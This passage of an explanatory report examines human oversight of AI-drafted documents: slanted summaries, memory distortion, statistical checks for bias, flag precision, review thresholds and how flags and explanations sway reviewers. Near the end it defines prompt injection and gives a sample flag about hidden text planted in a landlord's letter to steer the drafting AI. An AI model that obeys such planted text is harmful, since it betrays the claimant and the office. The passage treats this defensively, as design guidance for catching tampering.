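The effect is much smaller when the slant is more typical. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest, either in summaries from Wikipedia or in factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The researchers then asked for their views on related issues and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

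| Summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no particular slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant requested | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant requested | 3.36 |

Framing alone made a difference, even when nobody had asked for it. But the effect of the ordinary AI summary was only 0.14 standard deviations, which means a random reader of that summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral, so the gap doesn't prove that the AI summary was the slanted one.

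Small shifts matter more in an office that decides many close cases. Suppose an office would normally grant half its appeals, and slanted summaries move its officers against claimants by the same 0.14 standard deviations. It would then grant about 44%, so about 56 in every 1,000 claimants would lose an appeal they would otherwise have won, possibly without any of those decisions looking strange.

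People's views also shift when they write with a slanted assistant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the AI's position.

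Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance. The researchers' explanation is that people write the biased views themselves, and writing something can change what they believe. If so, a caseworker who only reads a finished letter may be less affected than one who writes with AI suggestions. However, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that suggestions can influence even people who ignore them.

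Reviewers who accept only what they agree with can still be misled by what a draft leaves out. The participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only what they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas that the AI had suggested. Similarly, a caseworker could agree with every sentence in summary B and never think about the call that Ms Hart returned.

Teaching reviewers about AI may offer only limited protection against biased drafts. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who knew more about AI were less influenced by a biased model, but the correlation was weak. Reading such drafts every day may also make staff more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Those experiments did not involve case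 notes, and nobody seems to have followed caseworkers over months to see whether their own judgement changes.

### When the draft changes the memory

An officer who was at the scene can notice what a police report leaves out, but only while they remember it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI-generated report can interfere with that kind of memory. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

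The false information made people's memory worse and changed how they saw the incident. The effect was greater among participants who identified strongly with the police, which is worrying because many people who review police reports probably do too.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors while reading the report, and watching body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues call both largely effective in the paper, but in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they more cautiously describe the protection as partial.

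Participants had only read about the incident, and an officer's memory of a real event may be harder to distort. The report also contained false statements, so the experiment did not test the effect of an accurate but slanted report. Memory matters even more when reviewing that kind of report, because the reviewer may have no other way to notice what is missing.

The first safeguard, looking for errors, is already part of a reviewer's job, so it adds no work if the review is genuine. An officer who skims the draft gets less protection and may later remember the draft's version when a lawyer questions them. Adams's advice to start with one's own notes implies that officers should write down what they remember before opening the draft. That would make sense, but Spearing and colleagues did not test it.

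Footage takes longer to watch than a report takes to read, some reviewers may not have access to it, and it may not settle every question. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) studied how an officer's false statements affect people's memory of body-camera footage, and describes viewing influenced in this way as biased. A supervisor who reads a slanted report first may therefore watch the footage with a less open mind.

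### A pattern no single letter shows

Some slant exists only across many drafts. Suppose the benefits office sends 1,000 letters about the same kind of decision, 500 to each of two groups of claimants. Every letter explains the right to appeal, but some add discouraging wording, such as "appeals can take many months". Such wording appears in 50 letters to group A (10%) and 75 letters to group B (15%).

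Appeals really can take many months, so a caseworker has no reason to stop any of these letters. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, the office can use a two-proportion test. Across both groups, 125 of the 1,000 letters, or 12.5%, contain the wording. The test divides the gap between the groups by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (0.15 − 0.10) / √[0.125 × 0.875 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.05 / 0.0209 ≈ 2.4

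If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur only about 1.7% of the time.

A caseworker who reads 200 of the letters in a day, half of them to each group, can expect about ten discouraging letters to group A and 15 to group B. But on about one day in six, group B would by chance receive no more of them than group A. The caseworker would also have to count a phrase that nobody had told them to look for.

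No one could identify the faulty letters afterwards either, because nothing distinguishes the 25 additional discouraging letters from the 50 that group B would still have received at group A's rate.

Human writing also contains such patterns. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analysed 1.8 million notes from a large American hospital. Physicians focused more on emotions when they wrote about women and more on bodily diagnoses when they wrote about men. Some of this may reflect real differences between the patients.

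Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by changing only the gender. The study used descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council. An AI model wrote a second version of each description with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, for example. Rickman left out records where the swap would not make sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and had four models summarise both versions.

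Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between summaries about men and women. Google's Gemma focused more on physical and mental health in its summaries about men, described their needs more directly, and more often played down women's needs. Councils allocate care according to need, so women could receive less care. Both models came out in 2024 and are now old, but they differed so much that an office cannot assume its own software is fair or will stay fair after an update.

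Rickman distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries for men and women cover different topics, from linguistic bias, where they describe the same topic in different words. A benefits office would need to look for both, for example by counting how often letters to each group mention the hardship payment and how often they call an appeal "difficult".

### Who should run the comparison

Caseworkers can help decide which phrases count as discouraging, because they know what puts claimants off. The comparison needs someone who has access to all the letters and the claimants' details, understands the statistics, and does not report to the manager whose team the software is meant to speed up. In a large office, this could be an analyst in the audit or quality team. This person also needs the authority to have the software changed or switched off, or the result will be reported but not acted on.

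The analyst has to compare letters about similar appeals. If group B's appeals tend to be more complicated, the letters may mention delays more often for good reason. Rickman's method rules out this explanation because the facts in both versions are the same. The supplier could run Rickman's test before release and after every update, but the office should repeat it on its own records because the supplier has an interest in the result.

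The tool used to measure wording can also be biased. Rickman considered three programs for scoring the tone of a text and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender. People who classify letters by hand should therefore not see the claimants' names.

Testing many phrases also produces false alarms. If the analyst compared 20 unrelated phrases, there would be a 29% chance that at least one showed a z of 2.4 or more in either direction, even if the software treated both groups alike. The analyst should choose the phrases in advance or check any surprising gap against the next batch of letters.

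A small office may have too few letters to detect this difference. With 250 in each group instead of 500, the same percentages give a z of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Even with 1,000 letters in total, the office would miss a true difference of this size about a third of the time, and it would need nearly 1,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Councils that use the same version of the tool could pool their counts, perhaps through a regulator, as long as they also use the same definitions.

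The office should keep the AI's drafts as well as the letters it sends. Comparing the gap in the drafts with the gap in the letters would show whether caseworkers' edits reduce the slant or add to it. Police departments cannot make this comparison with Axon's tool, which does not keep the original draft.

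## Choosing which drafts and passages to flag

Finding a slant spread across hundreds of letters requires an analyst, but most faults appear within individual drafts, and software can flag some of them for the caseworker. Flags also change how people read both flagged and unflagged text, so a flagger that does well in a test may not improve the review.

### Where flags come from

The simplest flags come from fixed rules. A rule can add 30 days to the date on Ms Hart's letter and flag the deadline of 12 March. With an up-to-date list of offices, another rule could flag the Mill Street address. Rules are easy to run and predictable, but they catch only the problems someone thought to write a rule for. They can also give needless warnings. For example, a hospital rule that warns about every patient on two particular drugs may ignore the test result that makes the combination safe.

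Software can also search the case notes for a line that supports each sentence of the draft. It should flag the claim that Ms Hart "declined to provide" her payslips, because the notes record no request. But it would miss omissions, sentences that are true but misleading, and any mistakes copied from the notes.

Evidence against an error is often available but unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the records of 95 tasks at which teams of AI agents had failed. In 72% of the tasks, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A problem was flagged in 31% of the tasks, but the error always remained. The study covers only failures, so it leaves out any flags that worked.

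The drafting model can also report how sure it is. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and had each system state its confidence in its answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence score between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the system. Chance would give 50%. The more accurate systems did no better on this measure than the less accurate ones.

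Flags based on confidence miss confident mistakes, and there were many of these. The systems were right 86% of the time when they answered "yes" but only 34% of the time when they answered "indeterminate", meaning the case was medically ambiguous. Their average confidence differed much less, at 89% for "yes" and 80% for "indeterminate". The researchers added a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever its stated confidence. They had expected this rule to waste effort, but it slightly reduced the average share of cases that needed review, from 53% to 49%.

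A second AI model can check the draft for problems that no rule covers, such as omissions and slant. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used AI judges to check translations of English sentences into formal logic. A judge could approve a translation, reject it and propose a correction, or mark it as unsure. The final version was right most often when the judge approved and, in most of the tests, least often when the judge was unsure, so people should look at the unsure cases before the rejected ones. Sometimes the judge's answer was unreadable, and the software kept the original translation. An office should set up its checker so that any draft it fails to check is flagged and not mistaken for an approved one.

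A checker that resembles the drafter may miss the errors the drafter makes. If the drafter mistook missing payslips for a refusal, a copy of the same model may well make the same mistake. Another supplier's model may help less than expected, since both models were probably trained on much of the same text. Suppose a checker finds 80% of ordinary faults but only 20% of those caused by a weakness it shares with the drafter. If half the faults are of the shared kind, it finds 50% overall, but a test that used only ordinary faults would still show 80%. Giving the checker a narrower task, such as finding the line where someone asked for payslips, should reduce the overlap. So should giving it evidence the drafter never had, such as the original recording.

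### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the benefits office runs 1,000 letters through a flagger, and 20 of them are faulty. The flagger finds 80% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It produces 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so its precision, the share of its 114 flags that are correct, is only 14%. The 886 unflagged letters include the other four faulty ones.

If q is the prevalence, precision depends on it as follows:

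precision = (q × share of faulty letters flagged) / (q × share of faulty letters flagged + (1 − q) × share of sound letters flagged)

| Prevalence | Flags per 1,000 letters | Correct flags | Precision | Faults in unflagged letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 80 | 47% | 20 in 830 |
| 2% | 114 | 16 | 14% | 4 in 886 |
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 in 893 |

The flagger is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer faults to find, while the flagger still raises false alarms on sound letters. If an office buys a better drafting system, a larger share of its flags will therefore be wrong unless it also adjusts the flagger.

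Flags with a precision of 14% can still be very useful. The caseworker in the earlier example had about 50 seconds to check each letter, or 840 minutes for 1,000 letters. If the caseworker spreads that time evenly, they catch about three of the 20 faulty letters in Lijo's model. If they spend it all on the 114 flagged letters, they have more than seven minutes for each and catch about 12 faulty ones.

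All this assumes that the caseworker takes the flags seriously. Suppose they act on 90% of the correct flags, but have come to rely on the flagger so much that they catch only 10% of the faults in unflagged letters:

faulty letters stopped = 16 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.10 = 14.8

That is about 15 of the 20, compared with eight if the caseworker had no flags and caught 40%. But about six in seven flags are false. If the caseworker gets tired of false flags and acts on only half of the correct ones, the total drops to 8.4, barely more than without flags.

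Neglecting the unflagged letters does less damage here because the flagger finds most of the faults. If the caseworker still caught 40% of the faults in those letters, they would stop 16 faults in total instead of 14.8. But if the flagger found fewer than 37.5% of the faulty letters and the caseworker behaved the same way, the office would do better with no flagger.

A flagger that finds fewer faulty letters can even work better. Suppose a stricter setting finds 60% of the faulty letters but wrongly flags only 2% of the sound ones. It produces about 32 flags, 12 of them correct. If the caseworker acts on 90% of the correct flags and still catches 10% of the faulty letters that weren't flagged, they stop 11.6 faulty letters. The original setting stops more only if the caseworker acts on more than 70% of its correct flags.

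### How people treat frequent warnings

Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Doctors can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless. If only 14% of flags are right, a perfect reviewer will dismiss the other 86%, and medical alerts may be even less precise. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that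 only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

A more revealing measure is how often doctors override a warning they should have followed. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Doctors were usually right to override allergy warnings, but less often right to override warnings about kidney function. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a system that filtered out unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 staff who overrode most often, and judged about a third inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

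*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones. This form of habituation is plausible, but override rates alone can't show how many of the missed true alerts doctors would have followed if there had been fewer false ones.

One remedy is to grade warnings by severity so that the serious ones stand out. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* calls this one of the most important measures against overriding, but reports no agreement on how many grades to use. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the one that didn't. This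 was not a randomised trial, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The 100% rate could also mean that clinicians weren't free to refuse.

Grading fails if too many warnings get the top grade. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where software issued 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused about half of all the alerts, so revising a single rule could have reduced the number substantially. If caseworkers ignore flags, a benefits office should look for such a rule before blaming them.

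### What happens to the text without a flag

In 2005, Galletta and colleagues published an experiment on how spell-checkers affect careful readers. They asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and some with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. In one sentence, a candidate named Bales "has proven himself in similar rolls". The software suggested changing "has" to "have" but missed that "rolls" should be "roles".

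With the checker on, students corrected more of the flagged errors. But they also introduced errors into correct passages that the software had flagged, and those with high verbal test scores left nearly twice as many unflagged errors in the letter. CNN's *Study: Spell-check can worsen writing* (2003) gives totals for the first 33 students. High scorers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while lower scorers averaged 12.3 and 17, so the checker removed almost all of the high scorers' advantage. This is worrying for a benefits office, which relies on its caseworkers' knowledge to catch the faults that software can't.

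People may also take a missing flag to mean that someone has checked the text. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged whether 24 headlines were accurate. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a label stating that fact-checkers disputed them. The label reduced belief in those headlines from 22.0% to 18.7%, but belief in the unlabelled false headlines rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.9%. When the researchers asked some of these participants about the unlabelled headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

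In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and three quarters of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp. The effects were much bigger than in the first experiment.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps used | Would share, "FALSE" stamps used |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
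| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still reduced willingness to share false headlines overall, from an average of 29.8% to about 21%. But if the stamps had covered fewer than about a third of the false headlines and their effects had stayed the same size, people would have been willing to share more false headlines than with no stamps.

Pennycook and colleagues point out that it is rational to trust an unlabelled headline a little more. This also applies to unflagged letters, which in the example of 1,000 have a 0.45% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for a letter picked at random. Reviewers go wrong if they treat 0.45% as zero, or assume that a flagger that checks only dates has also checked the reasons for the decision.

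When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that fact-checkers had verified, people stopped taking a missing stamp as a sign of approval. Software in a benefits office could similarly mark the deadline as checked and the reasons as not checked.

These experiments did not use AI drafts. The closest evidence comes from programming tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people missed most of the defects that had passed an automatic check. But everyone had the check, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have looked harder without it.

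### Sending only some drafts to a person

An office could go further and send out unflagged drafts without review. Chatrath and colleagues worked out how much human review this would still require. They used half of their 750 cases to choose a confidence threshold for each AI system, below which answers would go to a person, and tested the threshold on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which newer models have since overtaken, were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach at least 76% correct answers after review, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person, about a third more than Sonnet 5's 29.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

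The comparison is rough because some systems gave only a few distinct confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

No person reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right, which may be optimistic, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment averaged 76% even with the best suggestions. When the researchers lowered their assumption to 80%, the share of cases that needed review rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. Reviewer quality therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of AI system. It also limited the combined result, which no threshold could raise above the 90% assumed for the reviewers.

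A target of 76% would be far too low for benefits letters. The published figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers that would have gone out unreviewed were wrong, as were about 22% of those from GPT-5.4.

The right amount of review also varies within a single document. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used AI to extract facts from police officers' descriptions of road crashes, and calculated what share of the AI's positive findings a person would have to review for 90% of those findings to be right. The share was zero for six of the 16 facts, but 72.2% for wrong-way driving. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, because a system that never reported a wrong-way driver would be right almost every time. An office should therefore set separate thresholds for deadlines, payments and reasons.

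### Where to set the threshold

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes choosing the review threshold that minimises the sum of the harm from documents that skip review, the harm that remains after review, and the cost of reviewing. This leads to a simple rule for a single letter.

Let p be the chance that the letter is faulty, L the harm a fault does if it gets out, h the reviewer's catch rate, t the minutes a review takes and w the cost of a minute. Without review, the expected harm is p × L. With review, it is p × (1 − h) × L, plus t × w for the reviewer's time. Reviewing is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs:

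p × h × L > t × w

which means that the letter should go to a reviewer if

p > (t × w) / (h × L)

Suppose a ten-minute review costs £5, at 50p a minute, the caseworker catches 80% of faults, and a fault does £300 of harm, including harm to the claimant. The threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 300), or about 2.1%. A flagged letter in the example of 1,000 has a 14% chance of being faulty, so the caseworker should review it, while an unflagged letter, with a 0.45% chance, can go out without review. If a fault does £3,000 of harm, perhaps because people fall behind on their rent, the threshold drops to 0.21% and the caseworker should review every letter. A misspelt greeting that does £5 of harm isn't worth a ten-minute review, even if the flag is certain to be correct.

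Reviewers sometimes spoil sound letters, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did when they rejected correct suggestions. If s is the spoil rate and a spoiled letter does the same harm as any other faulty one, the threshold becomes

p > (t × w / L + s) / (h + s)

A spoil rate of only 1% raises the threshold in the £300 example from 2.1% to 3.3%.

A low catch rate also raises the threshold. If the caseworker caught only 10% of faults, the threshold would be 17%, and even the flagged letters would fall below it. The rule compares reviewing a draft only with sending it out unread, so an office could use it to justify dropping a review that doesn't work without considering other options, such as improving the review or having people write the letters.

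In practice, the threshold often depends on staff numbers. If the office has time to review only letters with at least a 10% chance of a fault, it is acting as if a missed fault costs about £63. Managers may have chosen that figure without noticing, even if they would not defend it.

To apply the rule, the office also needs the actual probability that a letter is faulty. It can't take this directly from the model's stated confidence, because a model that reports 95% confidence may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. The office can correct the model's scores by grouping several hundred past letters by score and having someone check carefully how many in each group were faulty. It also needs to know how long reviews take and how often reviewers miss faults or make sound letters worse.

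The best setting may also differ between reviewers. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reports an experiment in which 47 people edited texts with two simulated spell-checkers. In the easier texts, the sensitive one marked all 13 misspelled words and nine correct ones. The stricter one missed six of the misspelled words and marked three correct ones, so it also made nine mistakes.

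On these texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive checker, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On harder texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive checker, and the better editors did about equally well with both. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only one of the eight tests of whether the best setting depended on ability was statistically significant. Tests that also accounted for the text's difficulty gave somewhat stronger support.

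Gadala and colleagues also asked participants which checker they preferred. The 35 who had a preference were no more likely to choose the one that had helped them more, so an office can't rely on caseworkers to pick the setting that helps them most.

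## Wording and placing flags for people without technical training

Setting the right threshold is no use if the caseworker can't understand the flags. Suppose this one appears above the letter that cuts Ms Hart's housing payment:

> Low grounding score, possible injection.

A grounding score measures how well the source documents support a draft. Injection, short for prompt injection, means someone has planted text in a document to steer the AI that reads it. A caseworker who knows neither term will probably approve the letter anyway or pass it to the IT department, whose staff don't know about housing payments.

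### Rewriting a flag step by step

The message combines two problems. The caseworker can check whether the case notes support the letter, but has no way to tell whether someone has tampered with a document. The office should therefore start by splitting the message into two flags.

The low score came from the statement that Ms Hart "declined to provide" her payslips, so the first flag should begin there:

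> The letter gives Ms Hart's refusal to provide payslips as the reason for the cut. The software found no request for payslips in the case notes.

This wording gives what the software found without calling the letter wrong, because a colleague may have asked for the payslips by phone and forgotten to record the call.

A flag should name who could be harmed, so the caseworker knows how much the answer matters. It should also give the exact place to look, because "check the case notes" could mean reading 40 pages.

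Deciding what the caseworker should do is harder. Deleting the sentence would fix the letter, but if nobody asked for the payslips, the office may have had no good reason to cut the payment. The caseworker would then be sending a tidier letter about a wrong decision. The flag should send the case back instead, and give a contact for cases the caseworker can't judge. The finished version might read:

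> The letter gives Ms Hart's refusal to provide payslips as the reason for the cut. The software found no request for payslips in the case notes. If nobody asked her, she could lose her housing payment for something she didn't do. Read the entries for 10 and 24 February, the only ones that mention payslips. If they show that she refused, carry on reviewing the letter. If they don't, hold it and return the case to the person who made the decision. If you can't tell, hold the letter and call the decisions team on extension 204.

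This takes about 25 seconds to read. In the earlier example of 1,000 letters and 114 flags, reading flags this long would take 48 of the caseworker's 840 minutes of checking time.

### Flags the reviewer cannot settle

The second flag needs different wording, because nothing the caseworker reads will answer the question:

> Do not approve or edit this letter. The landlord's letter of 20 February, in Ms Hart's file, contains hidden text that may have changed what the AI wrote. Other letters may have the same problem. Press "hold" and call the security team on extension 310. Leave the document where it is. If Ms Hart needs an answer today, write to her yourself without using the AI.

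The software should also disable the "approve" button. Otherwise a busy caseworker could clear the flag by approving a letter they have no way to judge.

An office can sort flags into these two kinds by asking whether the reviewer could settle the matter using documents they can open and what they already know.

| What the software found | Who settles it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal deadline is less than 30 days after the date of the letter | Caseworker | The letter |
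| The case notes don't support the reason for the decision | Caseworker | The case notes |
| The office address is not on the current list | Caseworker | Local knowledge |
| The letter contains another claimant's details | Caseworker, then the data protection officer | The letter, then the system's records |
| A source document contains hidden text | Security team | The original file and the system's records |
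| The automatic check did not run | Technical support | The system's records |

If a draft letter contains another claimant's details, the caseworker can see that they don't belong and stop the letter, but can't find out how they got there or how many other letters contain the same mistake. A second person needs to investigate that.

Nobody seems to have tested flags worded like these on caseworkers. Researchers have, however, tested many of the choices that go into them.

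### Highlights and colours

Highlights can save time. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 students from American law schools read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Without AI help, the students took 1,338 seconds on average. When an AI had shaded parts of the text, they took 941 seconds, or 30% less, and answered about as accurately. A one-sentence AI summary saved no time, and students who had both the summary and the shading were slower than those who had only the shading.

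But the shading marked the words that had most influenced the AI's summary, not suspected errors, so the experiment did not test flags. It also included only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had judged fit to publish, so it could not show whether highlights help people catch a bad summary.

In an experiment closer to reviewing, *HoT* (2025) had 63 students check AI answers to maths and reading questions. Highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question cut checking time by nearly 25%. The students also became better at recognising correct answers, but reviewers mainly need help with wrong ones. *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

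We assumed earlier that linking each sentence to the case notes would halve the benefits office's average time to find a fault. If the links save only 25%, they still reduce the best checking time at 10% prevalence from 12.3 minutes to 10.3, and the residual fault rate from 0.85% to 0.64%.

Colours can also show how confident the AI is. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested this on 120 people who used GPT-3, now long out of date, to compare car sizes. In the last of three tasks, the AI's first answer was often wrong.

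| How the AI's figures appeared | Correct decisions in the last task |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Low-confidence figures in red | 53% |
| Low-confidence figures in red, the rest in green | 58% |

The colours worked because they prompted people to ask again. Among people who had asked the AI the whole question at once, 15 of the 31 who saw colours made a useful second query, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't.

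However, the researchers designed the last task so that the wrong figures would tend to be low-confidence ones. In ordinary use, many errors are high-confidence and would appear in green. Since adding green made little difference, an office could leave it out to avoid giving false reassurance. It should also use a symbol or underline along with colour, because some people can't tell red from green.

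*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports weaker results from a similar method. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with its uncertain words shaded red or pink. On the logic questions, the shading made people better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that could be chance. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice.

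This kind of shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. In Ms Hart's letter, "declined" might turn red only because "refused" would have fitted equally well. A caseworker who saw a few such marks would soon learn to ignore them.

### Links to the source

A link lets the reviewer see the evidence itself instead of the software's assessment of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some had only the document, some saw passages picked out by a keyword search, and some saw an AI-written explanation. Both the passages and the explanations made checking faster, but people who saw explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting the wrong ones.

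The study calls the passages a good compromise for simple checks, but suggests that people may be more accurate on complicated ones if they go through the whole document. It is simple to check whether anyone asked Ms Hart for her payslips, but judging whether a summary of her case is fair is more complicated, and a link to a single line could make that harder by hiding the lines around it.

How much text the link opens therefore matters. According to *LAQuer* (2025), some systems link to long passages, making people read irrelevant text, while others link to fragments so short that people have to search the surrounding text for the rest of the evidence. For case notes, a sensible compromise might be to open the whole dated entry with the relevant line marked.

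Reviewers also have to open the links. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 AI models. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but they did worst on factual accuracy. A reviewer who sees links may assume that someone has checked them. One precaution is to have a separate search choose the passages, as in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, so that the drafting model doesn't supply the evidence for its own claims.

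Links from the draft to the source can't show what the draft leaves out. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that also arranges the source documents by topic on a map and shows which areas the summary covers and which it may neglect. In a user study, people checked summaries faster and more accurately with guided layouts of this kind than with a simple list.

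A simpler option is for a benefits office to list the case-note entries that a summary doesn't use. For summary B in the earlier example, the list would include the entry about Ms Hart ringing back, but it would be long.

### When an explanation helps and when it only persuades

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers do better when the AI explains its recommendations. In the study, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. Depending on the condition, a screener saw no AI advice, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

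Over 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw the AI's advice were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations made screeners more likely to follow them but no better at choosing.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that screeners followed the AI's rejections on matters of opinion 12 percentage points more often when they saw a rationale, but that adding one made no significant difference to rejections on factual grounds. This held equally for the 72 experts and the other 156 screeners.

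The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It finds that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners who read rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel wanted to keep and were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The panel's view is also an opinion, so some of these rejections may have been defensible.

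However, the advice itself influenced people more than the rationales did. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% among people who saw no advice. The rationales seem mainly to have changed which recommendations people followed.

A flag resembles a recommendation to reject. If it came with a fluent argument, the caseworker might "correct" a sound letter.

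Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the effect in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by asking 623 members of the public to tell skin cancer from harmless moles in 12 photographs. For each person, an AI classified ten photographs correctly and two incorrectly. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to people's accuracy.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | On average |
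|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and AI-written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations raised average accuracy, but apparently by making people defer to the AI. Participants averaged 76% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 83% of the time, so copying it more often would have raised their score. By a rough calculation, explanations would do more good than harm here as long as the AI was right more than 58% of the time. But the 21-point drop matters more to an office that wants its reviewers to catch the AI's errors.

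Wrong predictions hardly affected the 153 primary care doctors who did a harder version of the task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and medical students deferred more on the same cases. But without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change.

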